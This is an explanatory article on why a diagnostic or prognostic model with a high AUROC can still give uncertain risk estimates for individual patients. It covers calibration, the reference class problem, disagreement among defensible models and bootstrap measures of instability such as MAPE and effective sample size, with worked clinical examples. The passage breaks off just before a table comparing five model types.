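# Why a diagnostic model with a high AUROC can still give uncertain risks for individual patients

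## What AUROC measures and what a patient's risk estimate means

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses information about a patient, such as age, blood results and ultrasound findings, to estimate the probability of a disease or event. Diagnostic models estimate the probability that the patient already has a disease, while prognostic models estimate the probability of a later event, such as death within 30 days. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers publish thousands of these models a year. Some are now in routine use. Doctors in British primary care, for example, use QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease when they consider prescribing statins.

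Developers test a diagnostic model on a group of patients and commonly use one number, the AUROC, to summarise how well it separates the sick from the healthy. A clinician uses the model on one patient at a time. Suppose a model with an AUROC of 0.92 gives a woman with an ovarian tumour a risk of 0.15 that the tumour is malignant. Her hospital refers women for specialised cancer surgery when the risk is 0.1 or higher, so she is referred, but with a risk of 0.08 she would not have been. The threshold and the AUROC are realistic. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) used the same threshold in a study of 59,400 ovarian cancer models, whose average AUROC was about 0.92. But the AUROC measures how well the model separates patients across a group, and the clinician can learn little from it about how far to trust the 0.15 for this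 woman.

### Ranking patients and getting the numbers right

A risk estimate is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a model gives a patient of having the disease or suffering the event. It is easiest to read as a count. If a model gives women a cancer risk of 0.30, or 30%, we would expect 30 of every 100 women with that estimate to have cancer (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019, *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*).

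The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. For example, suppose two patients with the disease have estimates of 0.60 and 0.15, and three patients without it have estimates of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. There are six ways to pair a patient who has the disease with one who doesn't. The 0.60 is higher than all three estimates for patients without the disease, and the 0.15 is higher than two of them, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

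AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of sick patients above a cut-off against the share of healthy patients above it, for every possible cut-off. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists why the area under this curve equals the share of correctly ordered pairs. In their example, one reader rated the CT images of 109 neurological patients on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Pairing each of the 51 diseased patients with each of the 58 healthy ones gave 2,958 pairs. With each tie counted as half a pair, 2,642 were in the right order, which gives an area of 0.893.

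The AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of dividing every estimate from a prostate cancer model by ten. The AUROC would stay the same, but a man whose risk is 40% would be told it is 4% and would decline a biopsy.

The division by ten destroys calibration, the agreement between risk estimates and the observed frequency of the event among the patients who receive those estimates. A real model can also rank patients well but be poorly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examined ADNEX, a widely studied model for ovarian tumours, in 894 women. Its AUROC was 0.91, but its risk estimates were too low on average, because 434 of the women had a malignant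 tumour, 23% more than the sum of the estimates. The prevalence, the share of patients in the population of interest who have the disease, was therefore 49% in this group.

Even good calibration would not show that the estimate of 0.15 is correct. A model that gave every woman in that group a risk of 0.49 would be well calibrated but would not separate higher-risk women from lower-risk ones. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, makes the same point with weather forecasts. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain is calibrated. A forecaster who announces 100% before every rainy day and 0% before every dry day is also calibrated, yet the two give completely different probabilities for any single day. Calibration in the strictest sense would require the estimates to match the observed frequency for every combination of values of the predictors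 (the patient characteristics the model uses). Van Calster and colleagues consider this practically unachievable.

### Thresholds and net benefit

Doctors recommend an action, such as referral or surgery, when a patient's risk is at or above a decision threshold. The threshold reflects how bad it is to treat a healthy person compared with missing a real case. When the risk equals the threshold t, acting and not acting should be equally attractive. Acting then has probability t of treating a real case, with benefit B, and probability 1 − t of treating a healthy person, with harm C. Setting t × B equal to (1 − t) × C gives C/B = t/(1 − t), which is the threshold expressed as odds.

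Wynants and colleagues calculate a risk threshold for ovarian tumours, measuring the harm of each outcome by the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness. They put a missed cancer at 95, a detected and treated cancer at 15 and an unnecessary operation at 5. Detecting and treating a cancer therefore reduces harm by 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. These harm values are rough estimates, and other doctors or patients would choose others. When clinicians from several countries discussed ADNEX, they judged thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable.

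The same odds appear in net benefit, a measure of how good the decisions are that follow from using a model at a given threshold:

Net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t)

Here TP (true positives) is the number of patients at or above the threshold who have the disease, FP (false positives) is the number at or above it who do not, and N is the number of patients assessed. Vickers and colleagues compare the weight t/(1 − t) to an exchange rate that converts unnecessary interventions into an equivalent number of detected cases. At a threshold of 0.1 the rate is 1/9, so nine unnecessary operations offset one detected cancer.

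In the ADNEX data, a threshold of 0.1 put 414 women with cancer and 164 without it in the high-risk group. The net benefit is 414/894 − 164/894 × 1/9, or 0.44. Advanced surgery for all 894 women would have found all 434 cancers but included 460 needless procedures, giving a net benefit of 0.43. The model's advantage is therefore equivalent to finding between one and two extra cancers per 100 women, with no extra needless surgery. That is a useful gain, but net benefit is a total over the whole group, so it would not change if one woman with cancer moved above the threshold and another moved below it.

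### Uncertainty about the outcome and about the risk

If a model puts a patient's five-year risk of death at 0.3, a doctor might explain that of 100 people with the same characteristics, 30 would be expected to die within five years and 70 to live. Riley and colleagues, who give this example, note that nobody knows which group the patient will be in. Statisticians call this uncertainty about the outcome aleatoric, and it would remain even if the 0.3 were exactly right. In diagnosis, the tumour is already benign or malignant, but the doctor faces the same uncertainty because women with identical predictor values can have different tumours.

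The other uncertainty is whether the 0.3 is right or should have been, say, 0.1 or 0.5. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and it comes from a lack of knowledge about the best possible model. A clinician who asks how far to trust the 0.15 is asking about this kind of uncertainty.

The AUROC makes it easy to confuse outcome uncertainty with uncertainty about the risk itself, because outcome uncertainty alone can keep the AUROC below 1. If half of all patients had a risk of exactly 0.9, the other half had a risk of exactly 0.1, and a model gave every patient the correct figure, some low-risk patients would still have the disease and some high-risk patients would not. Among pairs of one patient with the disease and one without, the patient with the disease would have the higher estimate in 81%, the two would tie in 18%, and the order would be wrong in 1%. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC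 would be 0.90, even though every patient's risk was known exactly.

### The reference class problem

It is much less clear what an "exact" risk would be for a real patient than for an invented one. A risk estimate describes a group, so this patient's 0.15 is the estimated frequency of cancer among women who share her values on the model's predictors. She also belongs to other groups, such as women who match her on those predictors and on family history, or women who match her on a different set of blood markers, and cancer may be more or less common in each. The logician John Venn observed in 1866 that any individual belongs to an indefinite number of classes. The difficulty of choosing which class should supply the individual's probability is called the reference class problem.

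Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer could match Sam to other people on age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise, and use their death rate. Matching on other variables would give a different rate. Dawid knows of little evidence that the rate settles, as more variables are added, at a "deep" risk specific to Sam. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because each added variable shrinks the matching group until only Sam is left.

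Different ways of dividing a population into risk groups can perform equally well. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) gives an example with six patients, three of whom go on to have the event. They are divided into a high-risk group of three with two events and a low-risk group of three with one. There are nine ways to do this, all with the same calibration and AUROC, but no patient is in the same risk group in all nine.

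In real data too, models that perform similarly overall can give the same patient very different risks. Stern reports a comparison by Lemeshow and colleagues of two models for death in intensive care, which had similar discrimination (ability to rank patients) and similar calibration. Across 11,320 patients, their average estimates differed by only 0.01, but for 19.8% of the patients the two estimates were more than 20 percentage points apart. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, with only three in common.

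Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) prove in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that if two such models disagree substantially about many people, data can show that at least one of them is wrong. One can find a large group on which the models' average predictions differ and measure how often the event happens in that group. The measured rate refutes at least one of the models, and correcting a refuted model makes it more accurate. Repeating this procedure a limited number of times produces two models that agree closely about almost everyone.

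This is a serious argument against treating disagreement as unavoidable, but it depends on conditions that medicine often doesn't meet. Both parties must accept the same data, or the same way of sampling patients. Two hospitals that see different patients, or measure tumours differently, do not meet that condition. The corrected model may also no longer be the type its developers set out to build, such as a logistic regression. And although the proof guarantees that the two parties will agree, they could still both be wrong. Roth and colleagues point out that outcome data can't be used to tell a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain from one where God chose the rainy half of the days in advance.

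Höltgen (2026) goes further in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, arguing that every probability, even for a die roll, depends on a choice of what to take into account and a rule for turning that into a number. On this view, there is no model-free risk that the 0.15 could get right or wrong. Probabilities remain useful because, when they are calibrated on the right groups, they predict how many events will occur. Someone who cares equally about each event can plan on that total without knowing which events will occur. This fits the ADNEX figures, where the model improved the total although nobody had established any individual woman's true risk.

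### Disagreement among defensible models

If we cannot measure how far an estimate is from a patient's true risk, and that distance may not even be well defined, we need a definition of "uncertain" that can be checked. One workable definition is that an estimate is uncertain when defensible models disagree about it. A model is defensible if competent researchers could have built it for the same purpose and it performs acceptably in the population. For the woman with the ovarian tumour, the estimate of 0.15 depends little on who built the model if nearly all defensible models give a risk between 0.12 and 0.18, but a lot if they range from 0.03 to 0.60. Wide disagreement shows that an estimate is fragile, but close agreement does not prove it right, because the models may all have been trained on the same flawed measurements.

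Barreñada and colleagues divide this disagreement by its source:

- **Estimation uncertainty** is the variation in a patient's estimate that comes from training the same kind of model on different samples from one population.
- **Model uncertainty** is the variation that comes from choices such as the algorithm, the predictors and the handling of continuous variables like age.
- **Applicability uncertainty** is the variation that comes from differences in how hospitals measure predictors and outcomes, and in the populations that supply the training data.

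If a model comes with any statement of uncertainty, that statement usually covers only estimation uncertainty. For example, the online calculator for CRASH, a model for patients with traumatic brain injury, gives one hypothetical 54-year-old a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. That interval doesn't include uncertainty about which predictors to use, what form the equation should take or which patients to collect data from.

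## Why AUROC can be high while models disagree about one patient

Suppose one hospital's model gives the woman with the ovarian tumour a risk of 0.15 and another's gives her 0.05. At the referral threshold of 0.1, only the first hospital would send her for specialised surgery. Both models may still have an AUROC of 0.92, because the AUROC uses only the order of the estimates, averages over a very large number of pairs of patients, and doesn't change when estimates are swapped between patients with the same outcome. The last reason matters most, because these swaps also leave calibration and net benefit unchanged.

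### Only the order of the estimates counts

The AUROC ignores the size of the gap between two estimates, so any increasing transformation, meaning one that keeps higher estimates above lower ones, leaves it unchanged. Dividing every estimate by ten is a simple example. Logistic regression provides a more realistic one. It adds a constant, the intercept, to the sum of a patient's weighted predictor values to get the logarithm of the odds of disease. Two hospitals might use the same weights but different intercepts, perhaps because one of them sees more cancer. If one intercept is higher by 1.1, that hospital's model gives every woman three times the odds that the other model does. An estimate of 0.15 becomes 0.35, and an estimate of 0.05 becomes 0.14, which is above the referral threshold. The two models still have the same AUROC in any group of patients.

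A calibration check would detect this kind of disagreement. Because the two models rank the women in the same order, all women given a risk of 0.05 by one model are given 0.14 by the other. Those women have a single observed rate of cancer, which can't equal both estimates, so at most one of the models is calibrated. Rank invariance explains how a model with a high AUROC can give everyone the wrong risk, but not how two calibrated models can disagree.

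### One patient hardly moves the average

In the ADNEX data, 434 women with cancer and 460 without it form 199,640 pairs. Each woman with cancer belongs to 460 of these pairs, or 0.23% of the total. If a new version of the model moved one woman with cancer from the highest estimate in the group to the lowest, the AUROC would fall by only about 0.002. Van Calster and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 0.93 for this AUROC, so the change would be too small to notice.

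Many patients can change rank at once with just as little effect on the AUROC. If some women with cancer move up the ranking and others move down, the pairs that become correctly ordered make up for those that become incorrectly ordered. This happens when developers refit a model on new samples. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a heart attack model trained on 500 patients. The AUROC mostly stayed between 0.77 and 0.82, while one patient's estimated risk ranged from about 0 to 0.8.

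### Patients can exchange estimates

Suppose Anna, Beth and Carla have the disease, and a model gives them risks of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. It gives three healthy patients risks of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05. Of the nine possible pairs of one patient with the disease and one healthy patient, only one is in the wrong order (Carla's 0.3 is below the healthy patient's 0.4), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

Suppose a second model gives Beth 0.3 and Carla 0.6, and gives everyone else the same risk as the first model. The diseased patients still have the estimates 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so the AUROC is still 8/9. Calibration doesn't change either. Under both models the six estimates add up to 2.35, against three actual cases, and a plot of outcomes against estimates has the same six points. With a treatment threshold of 0.5, both models produce two true positives and no false positives, for a net benefit of 2/6, or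 0.33. But doctors would treat Beth and not Carla under the first model, and the reverse under the second.

The same holds for any measure that uses only the estimates and outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues discuss 32 performance measures and calculate them for ADNEX. Their published data consist of an estimated risk and an outcome for each of the 894 women. If any two women with cancer exchanged their estimates, all 32 measures would stay the same. Even with just the six patients, we can assign the estimates in 36 ways that all give the same performance (six orders for the diseased patients times six for the healthy ones). Stern's nine equivalent groupings of six patients are a version of this argument with only two levels of risk.

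Among patients to whom a calibrated model gives a risk of 0.3, 30% have the disease, and the same holds at every other level of risk. The distribution of risks in the population therefore determines how they are distributed among the diseased and among the healthy, and those two distributions determine the AUROC. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, van Dalen (2026) simulated groups of 100,000 people whose estimated risks were exactly right. The AUROC was 0.67 when the risks formed a bell curve around 50%, 0.83 when they were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and 0.93 when most were close to one of the two extremes. Two calibrated models with the same distribution of risks therefore have the same AUROC, even if they give the same patient different risks.

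Exchanging estimates like this may not be possible with real models, because they calculate estimates from predictors, without the information that Beth and Carla both have the disease. Researchers could also detect some exchanges by checking calibration in subgroups. If Beth is 40 and Carla is 70, for example, the exchange changes the average estimate in each age group. The example therefore does not yet show that two models using ordinary predictors can perform identically and contradict each other.

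### Two tests that are equally good

Suppose 40% of patients have a disease and there are two tests for it, A and B. Each test is positive in 90% of patients with the disease (a sensitivity of 0.9) and negative in 90% of patients without it (a specificity of 0.9). The tests are independent given disease status, which means that once we know whether a patient has the disease, the result of A gives no information about the result of B.

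One developer builds a model from test A alone. Of 1,000 patients, 360 with the disease and 60 without it test positive, so the model gives everyone with a positive result a risk of 360/420, or 0.857. Among the 580 patients with a negative result, 40 have the disease, which gives a risk of 0.069. The model is calibrated, and its AUROC is again 0.90 because correctly ordered and tied pairs occur in the same proportions as in the earlier example with risks of 0.9 and 0.1. A second developer builds a model from test B alone and gets the same two risks, calibration and AUROC, and the same net benefit at every threshold.

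The table shows what happens to the 1,000 patients when they take both tests.

| Test A | Test B | With disease | Without disease | Risk from A alone | Risk from B alone | Risk from both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 324 | 6 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.982 |
| Positive | Negative | 36 | 54 | 0.857 | 0.069 | 0.400 |
| Negative | Positive | 36 | 54 | 0.069 | 0.857 | 0.400 |
| Negative | Negative | 4 | 486 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.008 |

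The tests disagree in 180 patients, or 18%. At any threshold between 0.069 and 0.857, the two models would give opposite recommendations for each of these patients. Given both test results, their risk is 0.4, the same as before testing, because the positive result multiplies the odds of disease by nine and the negative result divides them by nine. The models' estimates of 0.857 and 0.069 are both far from 0.4, but each is the correct frequency for its own reference class. For example, 0.857 is the frequency of disease among everyone with a positive result on test A.

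van Dalen advises clinicians who want accurate risks for individual patients to look for excellent calibration instead of a high AUROC. Poor calibration is certainly a reason to distrust a model, but here both models are perfectly calibrated and 18% of patients still get contradictory answers.

This particular disagreement can be resolved. With Roth and colleagues' procedure, we would take the 90 patients who are positive on A and negative on B, find that 40% of them have the disease, and conclude that both models are wrong about this group. A model that uses both tests has an AUROC of 0.97. But two hospitals that each run only one of the tests would not have the data to resolve the disagreement this way.

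The 18% figure also assumes that the two tests fail independently. They would never disagree if they always failed in the same patients, and would disagree in 20% of patients if they never failed in the same one. Each would have an AUROC of 0.90 in both cases, so the AUROC does not show which case applies to a patient.

Real models share many of their predictors, and their estimates usually differ by less than in this example, but the pattern is similar. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) used the records of 3.8 million English patients to build a series of models for ten-year cardiovascular risk. The simplest had the same predictors as QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3. The most elaborate added further medical history, calendar year and region, and filled in patients' missing values differently. All the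 models scored between 0.86 and 0.87 on Harrell's C, a version of the AUROC for events that happen over time. But among women with a risk of 9–10% under the simplest model, the middle 95% of the most elaborate model's estimates ranged from 4.4% to 16.3%.

However, these models were not all equally defensible. Calendar year contributed most to the differences, because the rate of cardiovascular disease was falling by about 4% a year. A model that omits this trend will tend to overestimate the risk of today's patients, which developers can correct. Stern reports a comparison without this complication, in which Steyerberg and colleagues applied four existing models for death after a heart attack to the same 40,830 patients. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.52. They concluded that models with different predictors can be similarly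 valid and still agree poorly about individual patients.

### What a high AUROC does rule out

If the sensitivity and specificity of both tests rise from 0.9 to 0.99, the AUROC of each single-test model rises to 0.99, and the tests disagree about only about 2% of patients. When two yes-or-no tests disagree about a patient, one of them must be wrong, so the rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates, which has fallen from 20% to 2%.

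For the patients who are still affected, the contradiction is worse. A positive result now gives a risk of 0.985 and a negative result gives 0.007, so the two estimates differ by 0.98, compared with 0.79 before. The risk given both results is still 0.4. Averaged over all patients, the difference between the models falls from 0.14 to 0.02, so an average would suggest that the problem had almost gone away. (The size of the contradiction also depends on prevalence: with the original tests and a prevalence of 0.02, the two estimates would differ by only 0.15.)

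The estimates move further apart because a calibrated model can only reach a high AUROC by giving most patients risks close to 0 or 1. Stern (2021), in *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models*, suggests reading the AUROC as a measure of how widely a model spreads risks across the population. A wider spread helps separate patients who need treatment from those who don't, but it also allows two models to differ more about the same person. For calibrated models, a higher AUROC limits how many patients can get contradictory estimates, but not how much those estimates can differ. Without calibration, even the number of patients isn't limited, since two models could both rank patients perfectly while one gave everyone a tenth of the other's risk.

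There is also a limit that applies whether or not the models are calibrated, but it concerns pairs of patients. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, show that, leaving ties aside, the share of pairs that two models both order correctly is at least

AUROC₁ + AUROC₂ − 1

Two models with an AUROC of 0.92 each misrank 8% of pairs. Even if they never misrank the same pair, they still agree on the correct order for 84% of pairs. But two models can rank a pair correctly and still give very different risks. One might give a patient with the disease a risk of 0.90 and a patient without it 0.10, while the other gives them 0.12 and 0.10.

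In practice, two models usually order patients more similarly than in the worst case. Ötles and colleagues trained a model to predict death in hospital on data from 1,000 intensive care patients, updated it using 5,000 others and compared the two versions on a further 2,577. They repeated this 40 times. Even when they chose the update partly for its agreement with the original, it reversed about 5% of the pairs of patients that the original had ordered correctly. Penalising these reversals during training cut the share to about 3% with no clear loss of AUROC, which is further evidence that AUROC doesn't determine how closely two models agree.

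Choosing the models with the highest AUROC doesn't reduce the disagreement much either. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, trained 1,000 cardiovascular models, each on a different random sample of 10,000 women. For a typical woman with a ten-year risk of 9–10%, the middle 90% of her estimates spanned 5.2 percentage points. Keeping only the third of models with the highest C reduced this to 4.3 points. The models had nearly the same C, with 95% of them between 0.865 and 0.868.

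### The AUROC also varies between populations

A model's AUROC changes when doctors use the model on a different group of patients.

A model's AUROC can also vary between settings. This is a separate problem from disagreement about individuals, since the two single-test models contradict each other in the same patients with the same AUROC. *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation in 469 models for cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had tested 1,603 times on new groups of patients. For a given model, the standard deviation of the AUROC between settings was typically about 0.055, after allowing for chance variation within each study. A model with an average AUROC of 0.7 could therefore have an AUROC anywhere from about 0.6 (poor) to 0.8 (good) in the next hospital. Further studies in other settings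 would give a more precise average but would not narrow this range.

The 2024 preprint of the study, *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model*, gives the example of CRUSADE, a score for the risk of major bleeding in heart attack patients. The first test on new patients gave an AUROC of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.87). After eight more tests, the average AUROC was 0.69, and the predicted range for a new setting was 0.5 (no better than chance) to 0.89.

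Part of the variation comes from the mix of patients. If everyone in a clinic had the same predictor values, even a correct model would give them all the same risk, so its AUROC would be 0.5. The rest comes from differences in how predictors relate to the outcome, for example because hospitals measure or define them differently. In an earlier analysis of 158 validations using clinical trial data, some of the same researchers found that the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. They attributed about half of the fall to the narrower mix of patients in the trials.

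Diagnostic models may be less sensitive to the mix of patients. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) argues that because a disease causes its symptoms and test results, a change in how many patients have the disease need not change the results typical of patients with or without it. The AUROC would then stay the same, as in the two-test example, where it is 0.90 at any prevalence. Differences in measurement, or in how advanced the disease is, could still change it. The collection of cardiovascular models that van Leeuwen and colleagues used provides little evidence on this, because only 16 of the 1,170 validations with the necessary information were of diagnostic models.

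## Measuring the spread by refitting the model on resampled data

A developer could measure how much a patient's risk estimate depends on the training sample by collecting many new samples of the same size, refitting the model on each and comparing the estimates. A thousand samples would show the full spread that comes from estimation uncertainty, but hardly any developers have access to that many patients. Statisticians therefore recommend the bootstrap, which draws new samples of the same size, with replacement, from the original data.

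### The bootstrap procedure

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, set out the steps for a model trained on N patients:

1. Use the finished model to estimate the risk of each of the N patients.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample by picking a patient at random N times, returning each one to the pool before the next pick.
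3. Build a new model on this sample, repeating every step that led to the original model.
4. Use the new model to estimate the risk of each of the original N patients.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 bootstrap models.
6. Store each patient's original estimate together with all of that patient's bootstrap estimates.
7. Summarise how much each patient's estimates vary.

Because patients are drawn with replacement, some appear in a bootstrap sample several times and others not at all. The probability that a given patient is absent from all N draws is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 0.37, so each sample contains about 63% of the original patients. These repeats and omissions imitate the chance differences in who would be recruited if the study were repeated.

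The samples have to be of size N, because smaller ones would exaggerate the spread and larger ones would understate it. Step 3 takes the most work. If the developers started with 20 blood markers and used an algorithm to select the best five, every bootstrap run has to start from all 20. Each run also has to repeat any tuning (choosing settings such as the depth of a decision tree), any filling in of missing values and any splitting of the data. The R package pminternal (Rhodes, 2025) has functions for these checks.

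### Instability plots, the 95% range and MAPE

The procedure produces a table with a row for each patient and a column for each bootstrap model. A prediction instability plot shows this table with each patient's original estimate on the horizontal axis and the bootstrap estimates on the vertical axis, so every patient becomes a vertical strip of dots. If all the models agreed, the dots would lie on the diagonal. A tall strip means that the patient's estimated risk depends heavily on who was in the training data.

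A few extreme models can lengthen a patient's strip of estimates, so Riley and Collins also mark the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each patient's estimates. The distance between these percentiles is the spread, or 95% range. With 200 bootstrap models, only about five estimates lie beyond each limit, which is a reason to run 1,000 if computing time allows. *Predicting 7-year-olds mental health in the perinatal period* gives a typical reading of such a plot, in which a child with an original risk of 0.2 had a 95% range from 0.10 to 0.30.

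The mean absolute prediction error, or MAPE, reduces a patient's strip to one number. If p̂ is the patient's original estimate and p̂₁ to p̂_B are the estimates from B bootstrap models, then

MAPE = (|p̂₁ − p̂| + |p̂₂ − p̂| + … + |p̂_B − p̂|)/B

Suppose the original model gives the woman with the ovarian tumour a risk of 0.15, and ten bootstrap models give her 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16, 0.19, 0.22, 0.28 and 0.36. (Ten is far too few in practice, but it keeps the arithmetic short.) The absolute differences from 0.15 add up to 0.72, so their mean, which is her MAPE, is 0.072. The bootstrap estimates range from 0.05 to 0.36, a spread of 0.31.

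MAPE is much smaller than the spread because it measures the typical distance from the original estimate, while the spread measures the distance from one end of the distribution to the other. If the bootstrap estimates form a bell curve around the original, the 95% range is about 4.9 times the MAPE, so a MAPE of 0.02 means a spread of about 0.10. A low MAPE also doesn't show that a model is good, since a model that assigns every patient the prevalence as their risk will hardly change from one large sample to the next.

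Riley and Collins also recommend drawing the calibration curves of all the bootstrap models on one graph. If the curves spread widely, the original model is likely to be miscalibrated in new patients, even if its own curve looks excellent in the data used to fit the model.

### A simulation in which the true risks are known

Nobody knows a real patient's true risk, so Riley and Collins first examined instability in a simulated population in which half the people have the event. A single predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.86, determines each person's risk, and ten other variables are noise. The researchers drew 1,000 separate training samples of 100 people and built a model on each with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks the predictors' weights and sets some of them to zero. They then applied all 1,000 models to the same 100,000 people.

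The instability was modest for the population as a whole. In 95% of the models, the average estimate was between 0.42 and 0.58, against a true average of 0.5. It was larger for individuals. One randomly selected person, whose true risk was about 0.5, received estimates from 0.14 to 0.85. This range covers all 1,000 values, so it is wider than a 95% range. Every model came from a properly drawn sample and the same method, and a developer with only one sample could not know which of these models they had built.

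Larger samples reduced the variation, but individual risk estimates were the last to stabilize. With 385 people, the calibration curves were fairly stable, but individual risk estimates still varied a great deal. Even with 5,000, the estimate for a person with a true risk of 0.5 could be off by about 0.1.

### Heart attack patients: 500 against 40,830

In their article on the "multiverse" of possible models, Riley and colleagues applied the bootstrap to data from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving treatments for heart attack. They used the lasso with eight predictors, including age, blood pressure and previous heart attack, to estimate the risk of death within 30 days. They built one model on all 40,830 patients and another on 500 of them chosen at random.

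| | 500 patients | 40,830 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days | 35 | 2,851 |
| AUROC of the original model | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Average MAPE | 0.023 | 0.0028 |
| Largest MAPE of any patient | 0.14 | 0.027 |
| Bootstrap estimates for a patient at 0.2 | About 0 to 0.8 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

Anyone choosing by AUROC would pick the model trained on 500 patients. Bootstrapping the AUROC would not have shown how uncertain the individual risks were either, because the AUROC stayed between 0.77 and 0.82 in 95% of the small-sample models. The range from 0 to 0.8 for a patient with a risk of 0.2 probably includes a few extreme models, because no patient's MAPE exceeded 0.14 and a 95% range of 0.8 would normally go with a larger one.

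With the same method and predictors, models fitted to the full dataset, which included 2,851 deaths, predicted nearly the same risks. The instability is therefore not inherent in the patients or the predictors.

Riley and Collins report intermediate cases from the same trial. With 752 patients, 53 deaths and seven predictors, a lasso model had an AUROC of about 0.79, and patients with an original risk of 0.4 had a 95% range of about 0.2 to 0.6. When they added 20 random noise variables to the candidate predictors, the average MAPE rose from 0.019 to 0.029. The lasso is designed largely to discard such variables, but in some bootstrap samples it kept them and dropped real predictors.

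### Restricting the comparison to good models

The cardiovascular study by Pate and colleagues allows a direct test of whether the spread comes from a minority of bad models that any competent developer would reject. They had records of almost 1.9 million women, so they could draw fresh training sets from a real population instead of bootstrapping a single dataset.

With training samples of 10,000 women, the middle 90% of estimates for a woman at 9–10% risk spanned 5.2 percentage points. Keeping only the third of models with the highest C narrowed the span to 4.3 points. Keeping the third with the best calibration-in-the-large, meaning that the average estimate came closest to its proper level, narrowed it to 4.8 points. Calibration-in-the-large is a weak form of calibration, and a stricter check might have removed more of the unstable models. But the span was still 4.0 points when the researchers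 kept the third of models whose estimates were closest, on average, to those of a model built on the whole population. An ordinary developer couldn't make that selection, because it requires the population model.

The size of the training sample affected the span far more than the choice among models did. The span was 14.4 points with 1,434 women and 1.6 points with 100,000, while the median C rose only from 0.857 to 0.868. The span was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, as sampling theory predicts, so halving the span takes about four times as many patients.

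### Effective sample size

Few patients would know what to make of a spread of 0.31 or a MAPE of 0.072. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, proposed converting the uncertainty into a number of similar patients. Suppose a doctor had no model but had seen n women with the same predictor values as this one, each with a probability p of cancer. A single yes-or-no outcome has variance p(1 − p), so the share of the n women who have cancer has variance p(1 − p)/n. The effective sample size, n*, is the number of women for which that share would be exactly as uncertain as the model's risk estimate p̂:

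p(1 − p)/n* = Var(p̂)

n* = p(1 − p)/Var(p̂)

Because p is unknown, the numerator uses the model's estimate of it. The denominator is the variance of the patient's bootstrap estimates. The woman's ten estimates have a variance of 0.0091, so n* = 0.15 × 0.85/0.0091, or about 14. Her estimated risk of 0.15 is as uncertain as a rate based on two cancers among 14 similar women, regardless of how many women were in the training data.

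For the large GUSTO-I model, if we treat 0.15 to 0.25 as a 95% range, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 0.026 and an effective sample size of about 250. That is enough for many purposes, but it is far smaller than the 40,830 patients in the GUSTO-I data.

Individual risk estimates are uncertain partly because the information in the training data is divided among the model's parameters. For ordinary linear regression, Thomassen and colleagues show that the harmonic mean of the effective sample sizes in the training data equals the number of patients divided by the number of parameters. Patients with unusual characteristics fall below this average. In a subset of 1,214 GUSTO-I patients, only 28 had arrived at hospital in shock. In a logistic regression with age and shock as predictors, these patients had effective sample sizes between 22 and 56. Leaving shock out of the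 model would have made their effective sample sizes much larger, but their risk estimates would not have accounted for one of the strongest predictors of death.

Effective sample size behaves oddly when a risk is close to 0 or 1. In logistic regression, the variance of p̂ is approximately Var(L) × [p(1 − p)]², where L is the estimated logarithm of the odds. Substituting this into the definition gives

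n* ≈ 1/[Var(L) × p(1 − p)]

As p approaches 0 or 1, the denominator can shrink towards zero and n* can exceed the number of patients in the training data. A very large n* for a patient with a tiny risk therefore doesn't mean that the training data included many similar patients. It may even result from extrapolating to predictor values that were rare in those data.

Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) extended the measure to machine learning in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*. They trained five types of model on the 23,034 American patients in GUSTO-I, with the same 15 candidate predictors, and tested them on the 17,796 patients from other countries. The models were logistic regression, the elastic net (a relative of the lasso), a neural network, and two methods that combine many decision trees, XGBoost and the random forest. The last column of the table gives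 the standard deviation that each median would imply for a patient at the average risk of 0.07.

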